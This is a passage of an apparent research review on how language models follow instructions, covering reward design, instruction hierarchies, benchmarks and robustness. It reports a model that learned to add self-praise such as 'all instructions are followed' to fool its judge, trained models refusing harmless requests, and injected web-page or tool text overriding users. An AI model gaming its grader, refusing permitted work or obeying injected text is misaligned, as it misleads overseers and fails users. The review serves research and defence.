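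When the judge model scored every constraint, the reward rose faster during training than with code, but the finished model was worse than one trained with code and the judge together. Peng and colleagues suspect that a judge is easier to exploit. Waiting for the judge, QwQ-32B, also took about 80% of the training time, even with eight processors set aside for it. A smaller judge with 7 billion weights, trained on QwQ-32B's outputs, ran on a single processor, but the model trained with it scored 80.0 on IFEval instead of 84.5.

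*AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses a judge for all requirements but gives it more help. The method, developed at Meta, turns each request into a rubric, a list of yes-or-no questions about the reply. For a request to revise a list of hikes, the questions are whether the reply recommends five to eight hikes, orders them by time, and replaces two hikes from the previous version. One model, trained on rubrics written by human experts, writes the rubrics for the training prompts. A second model, trained on experts' verdicts, answers the questions. Training raised the second model's agreement with experts from 0.515 to 0.728 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

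A reply earns a reward only if it meets every item. Training Llama 4 Maverick with this reward raised the share of prompts fully satisfied on the AdvancedIF benchmark from 51.4% to 58.1%, while rewarding the proportion of items met raised it to 53.6%. He and colleagues suggest that the stricter reward did better because it matches how the benchmark scores replies, and because partial credit lets more of the judge's errors into the reward. However, partial credit did better on instructions carried over from earlier turns, with 64.4% against 56.4%.

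Early in training, the model also learned to add sentences such as "all instructions are followed" to its replies, which misled the judge into passing them. He and colleagues added two criteria to every rubric, that the reply contain no such self-praise and that it be complete, and they report that this solved the problem. This kind of fix works only for tricks that someone has noticed. The benchmark's scores also come from a judge, OpenAI's o3-mini, whose agreement with experts was 0.723, so some of the measured gain could come from errors that the two judges share.

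### IFBench in 2026

The scores below 50% on IFBench are out of date. On Artificial Analysis' *IFBench Benchmark*, an independent leaderboard, xAI's Grok 4.3 leads with 83.3%, followed by Grok 4.20 and MiniMax-M3 at 82.9%. In May 2026 the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) reported 77.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 75.9% for GPT-5.5. The leading Claude models scored between 54.3% and 58.6%.

These scores don't follow general ability. Claude Opus 4.7 roughly tied with Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview on Artificial Analysis's overall index but scored about 20 points lower on IFBench. Declan Jackson of Artificial Analysis told Ai2 that following complex instructions overlaps little with coding and tool use, where laboratories focus most of their later training.

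Developers may also differ in how much they train on constraints like these. The 58 constraints and their checkers have been public since 2025, so a high score no longer guarantees that the constraints were new to the model. Pyatkin and colleagues found that models differ in what they sacrifice when a constraint gets in the way of the task, so a low score does not necessarily mean that a model is unable to follow the constraints. For example, the checker for "use no word twice" rejects a usable recipe that repeats a few words but accepts an unusable one that repeats none.

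### Ordinary requests

Most people who ask for a short, tactful email do not specify the number of letters or the first word of each sentence. Pyatkin and colleagues acknowledge that many real constraints are hard to check and that theirs can seem contrived. Better scores on their constraints would still be useful evidence if compliance with ordinary requests improved too, but several results suggest that one can improve without the other.

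The most direct evidence comes from a training run in which Peng and colleagues rewarded only hard constraints. The IFEval score rose by 6.3 points, while the CFBench score fell by 4. Most of the constraints in the training prompts were soft and went unrewarded, so the model may have learned to neglect them. Training on prompts with only hard constraints might have lowered the CFBench score less.

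In *MDP-GRPO*, training brought compliance with constraints on format, punctuation and length close to the maximum but did little for constraints that depend on knowledge, such as writing in a particular language. If a model answers in English when told to use Spanish because its Spanish is poor, training it with a checker for Spanish is therefore unlikely to help much.

Training can also improve how well a model handles complex requests while barely changing its score on constraints that a program can check. Training on rubrics raised Llama 4 Maverick's score on experts' complex requests by 6.7 points, but its IFEval score, already near the maximum, rose only from 89.9 to 90.0.

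## Experiments on instructions that conflict

The training prompts in the last section left out contradictory constraints, but an assistant in use can't avoid them. Suppose an operator's software can read only JSON, so the system message requires JSON in every reply. A user then asks for a short poem about rain, in plain text. Any reply will break at least one of these instructions, so judging whether it is consistent requires a rule for which instruction takes priority.

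Users need a rule for which instructions take priority even when the operator has asked for nothing unusual. A model that reads a web page for a user may find an instruction there to answer in French. If the model gives that instruction the same priority as the user's, whoever wrote the page can change the reply.

### An order of priority

Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *The Instruction Hierarchy*, proposed that system messages outrank user messages, and that user messages outrank the output of tools such as a search engine. OpenAI later added a developer level between system and user. In this scheme, OpenAI writes the system messages, and the company that builds an application writes the developer messages. Most of the experiments below instead use a single system message for the operator's instructions.

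The October version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) ranks fixed rules, which no message can override, above the instructions in messages, and defaults, which users can change, below them. OpenAI explains, for example, that a model should generally roast a user who asks for it, despite a default against abuse. Tool outputs and quoted text have no authority of their own. When two instructions at the same level conflict, the later one takes precedence, which matters most in long conversations.

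An order alone doesn't determine how much of the losing message survives. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, supply a procedure for this. It starts with B₀, the set of all possible replies, and works down the order. If Cᵢ is the set of replies that satisfy the next instruction, then

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if the two sets share at least one reply; otherwise Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁

The procedure keeps an instruction only if some reply can satisfy it together with everything already kept. For the poem, it runs as follows.

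| Instruction | Source | Can a reply satisfy it and all those kept? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply in JSON | System | Yes | Kept |
| Write a short poem about rain | User | Yes, with the poem in a text field | Kept |
| Use plain text | User | No | Dropped |

The model should return a JSON object that contains the poem, but this result depends on splitting the user's message into separate instructions. Guo and colleagues' formula treats everything a role asks for as one set. Read literally, it would drop the user's whole request, because no JSON reply is a plain-text poem, so an empty JSON object would be acceptable. In their text, however, they describe ignoring only the instructions that conflict, which fits the table.

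The procedure detects only outright contradictions. Wallace and colleagues use a stricter test. If the system message sets up a car salesman bot and the user asks it to speak Spanish, they call the request aligned, and the model should comply. They call a request to explain the Navier-Stokes equation, which describes how fluids flow, misaligned, even though the system message doesn't forbid physics. The model should ignore such a request if it can and refuse if it can't. The *Model Spec* also tells the model to respect the implied intent of a higher-level instruction as well as its wording. What an assistant will do for a user therefore depends on how broadly it interprets the operator's intent.

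### What released models do

Geng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Control Illusion*, tested which of two conflicting instructions models follow when each is easy to follow on its own. They combined 100 writing tasks with six pairs of contradictory constraints, such as at least ten sentences and fewer than five. They put one constraint in the system message and the other in the user's message with the task, then swapped the two, which gave 1,200 prompts. The table covers the short versions of the prompts. The last column shows the results when the system message added "You must always follow this constraint."

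| Model | Constraint met when alone | System's constraint met in a conflict | With added emphasis |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 90.8% | 47.0% | 63.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 85.4% | 42.7% | 49.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.2% | 20.3% | 32.6% |
| Llama-70B | 89.9% | 14.2% | 31.7% |
| Qwen-7B | 86.4% | 10.1% | 11.8% |
| Llama-8B | 80.3% | 6.8% | 10.8% |

Some of these failures were replies that obeyed the user, and others were replies that tried to satisfy both sides, for example by adding a French translation to an English text. Trying to satisfy both counted as meeting neither constraint. Inability can't explain the drop, because the same models usually met each constraint when it was given alone.

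Geng and colleagues also found that rank expressed in ordinary words influenced models more than the system role did. In *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time*, Zeng, Lee and colleagues (2026) report that on the same benchmark, when the user's message attributed one constraint to a person of high rank, such as a CEO, and the other to an intern, Llama-3.1-8B followed the higher-ranked person 42.1% of the time. It had followed the system message 6.8% of the time. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the test of rank put both constraints in one message.

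The IHEval test covers system messages, user messages, conversation history and tool outputs. Zeng and colleagues report its finding that stating their order of priority in the prompt helped little.

Newer models do much better, though unevenly. In *IH-BENCHMARK*, McCauley, Kan and Martin (2026) ran 32 model configurations five times each on 2,323 conflicts, either between the system message and the user or between the user and an instruction in text that a tool returned. On average, models followed the system message over the user 84.6% of the time, and the user over the tool text 69.6% of the time. On matched tasks without a conflict, average compliance was 96.6% and 98.3%, so most of the failures came from the conflict.

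Models that do well when system and user instructions conflict usually also do well when user instructions conflict with tool text, with a correlation of 0.83 between the two scores. But Grok 4.20 followed the system over the user 92.7% of the time and the user over tool text only 61.2% of the time, while Claude Opus 4.6 scored higher on the second test, with 93.1% and 100%. A developer who has tested only conflicts between system and user can't assume that a model is safe when tool text conflicts with the user's instructions.

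Results also varied by kind of instruction, which the averages don't show. Models kept to a permitted topic 97.1% of the time when the user wanted another, but obeyed a ban on all tools only 53.2% of the time. They resisted instructions in tool text to reply in another language, as in the French web page example, only 45.9% of the time, compared with 80.3% for instructions to disclose information. Models could usually pass the tool tests just by not following the tool's instruction, so some passing replies may not have completed the user's task.

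McCauley and colleagues found that average compliance rose from 78.3% to 93.2% when the system message not only stated a rule but also told the model to ignore attempts to override it. When the message also prescribed the exact refusal to give, the average fell to 85.0%. Replies that kept the rule but omitted the scripted refusal counted as failures, so the drop doesn't show that models broke the original rule more often.

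This result is compatible with IHEval's. A general statement that the system outranks the user requires the model to detect the conflict and infer how the statement applies. A clause attached to one rule supplies part of that reasoning. The later test also used newer models.

### Position, role and label

Unlike a user message, a system message comes first, carries a special role marker and often reads like a policy. If a model ignores it, any of these differences could be the reason. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, kept the text of each instruction fixed and varied only how it reached the model. They tested 14 open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) from three families and used a program to score almost 1.9 million replies. Their percentages count only replies that followed one of the competing instructions.

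When two conflicting lines were in the same message, models followed the first line 72% to 95% of the time, depending on the model. When the lines were in separate messages, they followed the first only 23% to 63% of the time. When an operator's line placed first in the system message conflicted with later lines, Qwen 3 models followed the operator's line 6% to 17% of the time and Qwen 3.5 models 12% to 42%. OpenAI's two gpt-oss models followed it 63% and 76% of the time. OpenAI had trained gpt-oss to follow the priority order, which is consistent with these higher rates, but the model families also differ in chat format and other respects. The smaller gpt-oss model often took no action, and including those replies lowers its figure from 63% to 35%.

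In tasks that involved calling a tool or writing a file, models followed a policy over a conflicting instruction less often when it was in the real system message than when the same text was in a user message with a label naming the operator. Every model showed this drop, which ranged from 6 to 49 percentage points. One possible cause is the placement of the tool definitions. Chat software writes them into the system message, so moving the policy also changed its position relative to them. The drop disappeared in tasks that only set an output format and offered no tools.

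In *Control Illusion*, the system constraint always came before the user's constraint, in a separate message. If Qwen-7B behaves like later Qwen models, its tendency to follow the user may partly have been a tendency to follow whatever came last. An operator could therefore repeat a policy after the user's message. In Qwen 3 models, moving the operator's line to the end raised its share of wins by 20 to 48 percentage points, but it then won a majority in only three of ten configurations. Tool text often comes late too, so a model that favours recent text is also more likely to follow stray instructions on a web page.

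Laddha and colleagues also gave each instruction a priority number and told the model to follow the one with the lower number when instructions conflicted. Reasoning before the answer helped most Qwen models follow this rule. In the largest Qwen 3.5 model, it raised the share of replies that did so from 75.7% to 95.4%. A stated order can therefore work for a newer model that reasons, at least when every instruction has an explicit rank. It still isn't dependable, because even with only two ranks, no model followed the order in at least 95% of all its usable replies.

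### Training on conflicts

Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to prioritize instructions by level, using two kinds of example. For instructions that agree, they split a request, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, into parts and placed the parts at different levels. They then trained the model to give the reply it would have given to the whole request. For instructions that conflict, they trained it to reply as if it had never seen the lower-level one. The trained model followed the higher-level instruction much more often, but it sometimes ignored or refused harmless requests.

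Guo and colleagues used reinforcement learning with checkers instead. They chose easy requirements, such as including the word "kiwi" or writing valid JSON, so that a failure would usually mean a wrong choice between instructions and not a lack of ability. Another model wrote the conflicting lower-priority messages during training, and revised them after seeing which ones made the trained model give way. Some tasks contained a harmless request that only looked forbidden, and refusing it counted as a failure. Without such tasks, a model could earn a high reward by refusing whenever it saw a password. The results for GPT-5-Mini were:

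| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| System against user | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| Developer against user | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| System against developer | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Chat win rate against OpenAI's o1 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| User preference score | 0.46 | 0.40 |

The conflict tests used different tasks from the training, so the model hadn't merely memorized the exercises. But language models graded many tests of this kind, and they often misjudge conflicts. The model also did not improve on conflicts between system and developer instructions.

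Guo and colleagues call the losses in the last two rows slight. These losses may matter more to most users than the gains, because the chat questions represent ordinary ChatGPT conversations, few of which contain conflicting instructions. The researchers had mixed some general tasks into the training to prevent such losses. Tulu's training on checkable constraints caused similar losses.

Preference training can also teach the order of priority. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (Chen, Kariyappa and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes goals (what to do) from constraints (limits on how to do it). Existing training sets from OpenAI and NVIDIA had no conflicts between two goals, so the researchers built 9,544 of them. In one, the system message is an instruction to put the user's message inside XML tags, while the user's message is an instruction to swap the upper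 and lower case of the system message. The preferred reply puts the user's sentence in tags, and the rejected reply swaps the case of the system's sentence. A program can produce both replies, so nobody has to judge them.

Hardly anyone would send such a request, but DPO on these pairs improved behaviour on four benchmarks of more realistic conflicts. Chen and colleagues measured performance with a conflict as a percentage of performance on the same task without one. This percentage rose by 34.3 points for Qwen3.5-9B and 19.4 for Gemma4-12B-it. Little of the gain came from the models getting worse at tasks without a conflict, which would also raise the percentage. Average performance on those tasks and on four general tests changed by only +1.7 and −1.1 points.

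One of their selected cases closely resembles the Paris reply that opened this report. The model had to translate a French text into Korean, and the text contained a question. It answered the question in Korean before training and translated it afterwards. The training seems to have taught the model to treat lower-priority text as material to work on, which suits translation but is wrong when a user is asking the assistant a real question. Chen and colleagues found a few cases in which the model did better with a conflict than without one. They take this as a sign of over-defence and recommend adding examples without conflicts.

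They also added their pairs to 6,306 examples from NVIDIA's set, and the combination beat the NVIDIA examples alone by 18.0 and 10.5 points. The combined set was two and a half times as large, so some of the gain may come from the extra data rather than the new type of conflict.

Real products can have more than three or four levels. Bolliger and Jäger (2026), in *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, train on five: platform rules, the developer's system prompt, a user's saved settings, the user's message, and data or tool outputs. Five levels make ten pairs that can conflict. Standard DPO treats all violations as equally serious, so the researchers subtract a margin inside its loss:

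−log σ(βΔ − δ)

Here Δ is how much further training has raised the log-probability of the right reply than that of the wrong one. A larger margin δ requires a larger Δ before the loss becomes small. Numbering the levels from 0 (platform) to 4 (tools), a conflict in which level i should beat level j has the margin

δ = 0.3 × (j − i) × (4 − i)

If tool text conflicts with a platform rule, the margin is 0.3 × 4 × 4 = 4.8. If it conflicts with the user's message, the margin is 0.3 × 1 × 1 = 0.3, the smallest of the ten. Bolliger and Jäger report that on Llama-3.1-8B, this version of DPO followed the order more often than the standard one and refused needlessly half as often. From a user's point of view, though, the weighting is an odd choice, because it puts the least pressure on the model to keep tool text from overriding the user, and *IH-BENCHMARK* found current models weaker at this on average.

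### Inside the model

A model that follows the wrong instruction may have failed to register the conflict, or may have registered it and favoured the wrong instruction. In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) looked for evidence of which had happened in models' activations, the numbers a model computes at each layer as it processes a prompt. They tested eight models on 41 pairs of contradictory constraints. Every model met more than 90% of constraints when they did not conflict, but the share of conflicts in which a model followed the system message ranged from 10% for Llama-3.1-8B to 96%.

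Llama followed a constraint less often when it was in the system message and the conflicting one was in the user's message than when both were in the user's message. Balp-Straffon and colleagues call this pattern "anti-hierarchy". It might have a simpler cause, since Laddha and colleagues found in other models that the first of two instructions has a strong advantage when both are in one message, but loses much of it when they are in separate messages.

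The researchers then trained a probe, a simple classifier, on Llama's activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything, to predict which side it would follow. The probe was right 97% of the time, averaged over the two outcomes. A classifier given only the type of conflict, which side made which demand and how each was phrased reached 80%, because some constraints nearly always win. The activations therefore carry information about the outcome beyond those features. This is not very surprising, because a model about to write JSON has to differ internally from one about to write prose. The result doesn't show that Llama represents which side ought to win.

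Changing the outcome is a stronger test than predicting it. For each of four conflicts, the researchers found a direction in the activations that separated following the system from following the user, then averaged the four directions. Adding this average to the activations at layer 12 while the model wrote raised the share of coherent replies that followed the system from 0.132 to 0.530. The researchers tested each conflict in two versions, with the constraints swapped between system and user, and the share hardly changed in two of the eight combinations. Another direction, which best predicted the outcome, was poor at controlling it and raised the share only to 0.156. All of this steering evidence comes from one small model and four conflicts about format and style.

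Zeng and colleagues obtained larger effects with a different method, V-Steer, which leaves the model's weights unchanged. It adjusts attention heads, the parts of a model that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. V-Steer finds the heads through which the user's conflicting text influences the first token of the reply more than the system prompt does. In those heads, it strengthens the signal from the system prompt and weakens the signal from the user's text. On the short *Control Illusion* prompts, compliance with the system prompt rose from 6.8% to 83.5% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 14.2% to 83.2% for Llama-3.1-70B.

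These models could therefore obey the system instruction, but they gave the two instructions the wrong relative weight. However, V-Steer can't determine which instruction should take priority. When Zeng and colleagues used it to strengthen the lower-ranked person's constraint over the higher-ranked person's, Llama-3.1-8B's compliance with the higher-ranked person fell from 42.1% to 14.9%. The method also requires access to the model's internals, so whoever runs the model can use it, but the user can't.

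### When deferring to the operator serves the user

In all these experiments, the model succeeds if it obeys the higher-ranked instruction. Whether this also helps the user depends on why the operator gave the instruction. In the poem example it does, because software that expects JSON might show an error instead of a plain-text poem. A tutoring service may tell the model to give hints but not answers, as in one of Guo and colleagues' tests. A student who demands the answer doesn't get it, but may well learn more.

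Other operator instructions benefit the operator but work against the user's interests. *IH-BENCHMARK* includes system messages that forbid the model from mentioning competitors. A shopper has good reason to ask whether another shop sells the same product for less, but the model gets credit on the benchmark for withholding the answer. An instruction can also fail the user when there is no conflict of interest. For example, an operator who wrote "reply in English" to keep the product consistent may not have thought of customers who read only Spanish.

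In the *Model Spec*, OpenAI gives developers broad latitude and relies on competition to restrain them, reasoning that an application with overly restrictive rules will lose users to its rivals. This argument is plausible for restrictions that users notice but much weaker for hidden ones. A shopper who never learns that the model was avoiding mention of competitors has no reason to leave. OpenAI acknowledges in the same document that users may not know about the developer's messages and may have different goals from the developer. It commits to being open about the important rules behind the model's behaviour in ChatGPT and its other consumer products, and encourages outside developers to do the same but doesn't require it.

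The model could reduce the problem by telling the user that it has set aside part of a request. It wouldn't have to reveal the operator's message, and the user could then try another service. Models rarely do this. Geng and colleagues found that their six models seldom acknowledged a conflict. Laddha and colleagues tested models with two competing instructions and found that, among replies that followed either instruction, no model flagged the conflict or hedged in more than 3%.

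## Stress tests: reworded instructions and many instructions at once

A model can break an instruction even when nothing conflicts with it. To test this, researchers take a prompt whose instructions can all be satisfied in one reply, reword it slightly or add constraints, and count how many replies still comply. IFEval is a convenient source of such prompts because leading models score near the maximum on it. If a model passes the original prompt but fails a close variant, the failure is probably not due to a lack of ability.

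### Ten versions of one request

*Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced IFEval++, which adds nine variants to each of IFEval's 541 prompts. A language model wrote three variants of each kind in the table. The picnic prompts are invented.

| Kind | Prompt |
|---|---|
| Original | Write a picnic invitation in at most 50 words. |
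| Rewording | Invite people to a picnic, and keep the message to 50 words or fewer. |
| Harmless extra constraint | Write a picnic invitation in at most 50 words. Put it in one paragraph. |
| Changed value | Write a picnic invitation in at most 60 words. |

The extra constraint doesn't count towards the score, because the checkers test only the original constraints. Some constraints, such as replying in JSON, have no value to change. For those, the third kind of variant keeps the constraint and changes the task.

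The score, reliable@k, is 1 if a model passes all k versions of a request and 0 if it fails any of them. Averaged over the benchmark, reliable@10 is the share of requests a model gets right in all ten versions, and reliable@1 is ordinary accuracy.

A single faulty variant would therefore make every model fail the whole request. To filter these out, Dong and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini the checkers' code and had it look for prompts that the code could not score fairly. It caught 898 of 900 deliberately faulty prompts. The team also repaired some of IFEval's own prompts, including one that required the model to repeat a text containing commas without using any.

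They tested 46 models. The middle columns below each cover four versions, the original and three variants of one kind.

| Model | Original only | With rewordings | With extra constraints | With changed values or tasks | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95.9% | 90.4% | 86.5% | 88.7% | 78.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 92.1% | 88.9% | 80.0% | 80.6% | 71.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (November 2023) | 61.6% | 48.4% | 41.0% | 37.8% | 27.9% |
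| Qwen3-0.6B | 58.0% | 41.4% | 33.3% | 34.2% | 22.2% |

GPT-5 was the most reliable model but still lost 18.3% of its original score. Qwen3-0.6B lost the most, 61.8%. The models' ranking also changed, with Google's Gemma-3-27B moving from 17th among the 26 open models on the original prompts to seventh on all ten versions.

These drops are less alarming than they look, because passing all ten versions is harder than passing one, even if no variant is harder than the original. If GPT-5 passed each version 95.9% of the time, independently of the others, it would pass all ten only 66% of the time. It did better than that because its failures were concentrated in the same requests. The results still show that one pass is weak evidence that a model can handle a request however a user words it.

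Sampling randomness doesn't account for the drops either, since small changes to the prompt reduced reliability more than repeated sampling did. When Llama-3.3-70B answered the same prompt ten times with normal randomness, it passed all ten times on 85.6% of prompts. With randomness turned off, it passed all ten slightly different versions of a request only 71.0% of the time. For Qwen3-8B, the figures were 71.0% and 58.8%.

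### Why rewording does the least harm

Most models handled rewordings best. Dong and colleagues suggest that a new wording changes only what the model has to interpret, not the reply it has to write. An extra constraint or a new value also changes how the model has to plan and write the reply.

Their pilot experiment shows how sensitive a model's writing can be to small changes in a length limit. They took 48 prompts that set a word count and varied the number from 50 to 800 in steps of ten, with "at least", "at most" or "around" in front of it. That gave 10,944 prompts for Qwen3-8B. Changing "at most 600" to "at most 610" made the model fail many of them. Any reply that met the first limit would also have met the second, but the new number evidently led the model to write a different text that was too long. Results were least stable with "around", which sets both a lower and an upper limit.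 The larger Qwen3-32B was also unstable.

Some of the loss on changed values occurs because the new values make the task harder. In one of Dong and colleagues' examples, "at least 400 words" becomes "around 450 words", which is a harder target. A model that fails the second prompt may be consistent but not capable enough to meet it. Rewordings don't have this problem, so they give the cleanest measure of sensitivity to wording. Adding three of them lowered GPT-5's score by 5.5 points.

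The type of constraint matters a great deal. Averaged over six leading models, accuracy on single prompts that required a title was 99.1%, and the share passed in all ten versions was 96.0%. For replies entirely in capital letters, the figures were 79.7% and 38.7%. The picnic email's constraints fall between these extremes:

| Constraint | Single prompts | All ten versions |
|---|---|---|
| No commas | 97.9% | 86.6% |
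| Required closing phrase | 93.3% | 74.4% |
| Number of words | 89.7% | 63.3% |

Dong and colleagues suspect that tokenization causes some of the trouble, because tokens don't correspond neatly to words and a model may not have learned which ones contain lowercase letters.

A system message describing the assistant as highly skilled at following instructions did not improve reliability. System messages that told the model to adapt to a particular kind of user, such as a finance manager, lowered reliable@10 by up to 8.2%, although the same message could lower one model's score and leave another's almost unchanged.

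### Making compliance steadier

The most effective remedy was to sample several replies and keep one that passed the checks. With three samples per prompt, Qwen3-4B overtook Llama-3.3-70B, the best open model without sampling, and the gains levelled off at around twelve samples. But Dong and colleagues selected replies with the same checkers that scored them, so these results are a best case. A product would have to extract the constraints from the user's prompt, perhaps with a language model, and then run a checker for each. Where no checker exists, a judge model has to choose, and Elder and colleagues found that choosing with a judge achieved less than half of the gain possible with checkers.

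Training on close variants also helped. Dong and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on about 6,600 new variants of IFEval prompts, paired with Llama-3.3-70B replies that had passed the checkers. Qwen's reliable@10 rose from 34.8% to more than 45%, while training on Alpaca, a general set of instructions and responses, lowered it slightly. However, the training variants came from the same 541 prompts as the test, and the researchers removed only exact duplicates, so the gain may not carry over to unrelated requests.

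DPO on the same variants did worse than SFT, possibly because of how the researchers chose the rejected replies. When every sampled reply to a prompt passed, they labelled the longest one as rejected, so some pairs taught the model to avoid a reply that complied. Even the rejected replies that failed might have met most of their constraints.

More reasoning usually helped, especially for GPT-5-mini, but it made Qwen3-32B less reliable, a mixed result like those of the earlier experiments on reasoning.

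A system could also try to predict a failure before the model writes anything, then switch to another wording. Asking the model how confident it is doesn't work. Dong and colleagues had two models rate their confidence from 0 to 9 and measured how well the ratings separated prompts each model would follow from those it wouldn't. They used AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen failure, so guessing scores 0.5.

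| Predictor | Qwen3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.549 | 0.518 |
| How predictable the model finds the prompt | 0.497 | 0.529 |
| Probe on hidden states | 0.757 | 0.759 |

As in the experiments on conflicting instructions, Dong and colleagues trained the probe on the model's activations. They used 200 successes and 200 failures for training and 600 of each for testing. The activations so carry some information about the outcome that the model's stated confidence doesn't reflect. The probe may score well partly because it detects prompts with difficult constraints, such as all capitals, which would not help to choose between two wordings of the same request. The reported scores are also slightly optimistic because they come from the layer that did best on the test prompts. Even at face value, they mean that the probe puts about one pair in four in the wrong order,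 too many for a product to rely on.

### Multiplying the odds

The estimate applied earlier to Eliav's results assumes that a model meets each constraint independently with the same probability p, so it meets all n with probability pⁿ. At p = 0.95, this is about 60% for ten constraints and 36% for twenty. To meet all twenty constraints in 90% of prompts, a model would need to meet each one about 99.5% of the time.

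Either assumption could be wrong. Failures might cluster in the same replies, and p might fall as the number of constraints grows.

In *When Instructions Multiply*, Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues (2025) tested both assumptions. They took 216 writing tasks from IFEval and gave each one to ten constraints, drawn from 15 types that checkers can score. The tasks stayed the same as constraints were added, so harder tasks could not explain a decline in performance. They also excluded contradictory combinations, such as all capitals with all lowercase.

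The first two columns of figures below show how often models met a constraint when it was the only one and when it was one of ten. The next two raise those rates to the tenth power to estimate how often models would meet all ten constraints, and the last shows how often they did.

| Model | Met alone | Met among ten | Estimate from "alone" | Estimate from "among ten" | All ten met |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
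| o3-mini, high reasoning effort | 100% | 98% | 100% | 82% | 78% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 95% | 93% | 60% | 48% | 48% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 95% | 92% | 60% | 43% | 38% |
| GPT-4o | 94% | 85% | 54% | 20% | 21% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 95% | 75% | 60% | 6% | 2% |

Constraints can be treated as approximately independent, but p falls as more are added. Harada and colleagues made a more careful version of this calculation for six models, using a separate rate for each type of constraint. At ten constraints, predictions from rates measured one at a time were off by 34 percentage points on average, while predictions from rates measured with ten constraints present were off by 2. A developer who tests each constraint alone and multiplies the results will greatly overestimate how often the model follows all of them.

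Predictions based on prompts with fewer constraints have the same problem. Harada and colleagues fitted a curve that uses only the number of constraints to predict how often a model follows all of them. Its prediction for ten constraints was off by 15 points on average when the curve was fitted to data on up to five, and by 3 points when it was fitted to data on up to nine. It is safest to test a prompt with as many constraints as it will have in use.

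Small differences in how reliably models follow each constraint lead to large differences in how often they satisfy every constraint in a long list. GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B both have published IFEval scores of about 84%, but with ten constraints, one fully satisfied 21% of prompts and the other 2%. Reasoning improved the results. DeepSeek-R1 fully satisfied twice as many ten-constraint prompts as DeepSeek-V3, which has no built-in reasoning, and o3-mini rose from 53% at low reasoning effort to 78% at high.

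All these models are from 2025 or earlier, but newer ones show the same pattern at higher numbers of constraints. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 94% on Eliav's essays with ten constraints and 24% with forty. If its success rate per constraint had stayed constant, it would have scored 78% with forty.

### Constraints that share one text

One possible reason that p falls is that the model has a limited capacity for keeping track of constraints. Another is that the constraints make one another harder to meet, as in the soft conflicts that Elder and colleagues described. The second set of tests by Harada and colleagues shows how difficult it is to tell these explanations apart. They gave models 500 short Python problems with up to six style rules, such as two-space indentation and lines of at most 79 characters. When the line limit was the only rule, Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept to it 97% of the time and Gemini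 1.5 Pro 99%. With the other five rules added, the rates fell to 2% and 20%. The models' code still solved the problems about as often as before.

One of the other five rules required the MIT License notice, a standard legal text with long sentences. A model that pastes in the notice without breaking its lines will produce lines longer than 79 characters. This may not be the whole cause, but it would be a conflict between two rules rather than a limit on how many rules the model can follow.

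Kutomanov (2026) argues in *Instruction Capacity* that most tests of many instructions can't separate the effect of the number of constraints from the effect of task difficulty, because the two rise together. Constraints on length, punctuation and letter case all apply to the same text, so each new one leaves fewer acceptable ways to satisfy the rest, even when none of them contradict each other outright.

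IFScale, a 2025 benchmark by Jaroslawicz and colleagues, uses only one type of constraint. A model has to write a business report that includes between 10 and 500 given words. According to Kutomanov's account, the best of 20 models included 68% of the words when there were 500. As the list grew, OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were almost perfect up to a point and then deteriorated quickly, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 declined steadily, and GPT-4o lost most of its accuracy early. When the list was long, most errors were omissions. With 150 to 200 words, models were most likely to miss those late in the list, but with the longest lists they missed words throughout.

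Even these constraints interfere with one another, because the words must all fit into one coherent report. IFScale rejects bare lists of the words, which would otherwise be an easy way to pass.

Kutomanov's own test avoids the interference between instructions by using text with no meaning. The model receives a stream of random nouns and a list of replacement rules, such as "lake" becomes "stone", and has to copy the text with the replacements made. Each rule applies to a different word and no replacement triggers another rule, so obeying one rule never makes another harder to obey. A program can determine the correct word at every position.

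GPT-4o mini still failed as the load grew. Kutomanov ran 2,958 prompts with between 1 and 256 rules and scored 642,430 replacements. He defines a model's instruction capacity as the number of rules at which it makes a chosen share of replacements correctly. With that share set at 95%, GPT-4o mini's capacity was about 37 or 38 rules, or 18 to 19 if every word in the text needed replacing. Interference between constraints can't explain this decline, so at least some of it comes from the load itself.

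The number of rules was only part of that load. With eight rules and a text made up of eight different words, all of which needed replacing, the model got about half the replacements right. With eight rules and 64 different words, it got nearly all of them right, even though the text was longer. Accuracy also depended on position in the reply. It was stable at the start, but further on, each doubling of the distance from the start divided the odds of a correct replacement by about 14. For example, odds of 1,000 to 1 (99.9%) at some point in that stretch would fall to about 69 to 1 at twice the distance and 5 to 1 (83%) at four times the distance.

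A capacity of 38 rules doesn't mean the model can follow 38 rules without a mistake. If each rule applied once and failures were independent, 95% accuracy per replacement would give a perfect reply only 14% of the time. The figures also describe one small model from 2024 on a task with no practical use. They can't be used to work out how many constraints are safe for an email, although Kutomanov hopes to develop the method into a measuring tool for ordinary prompts.

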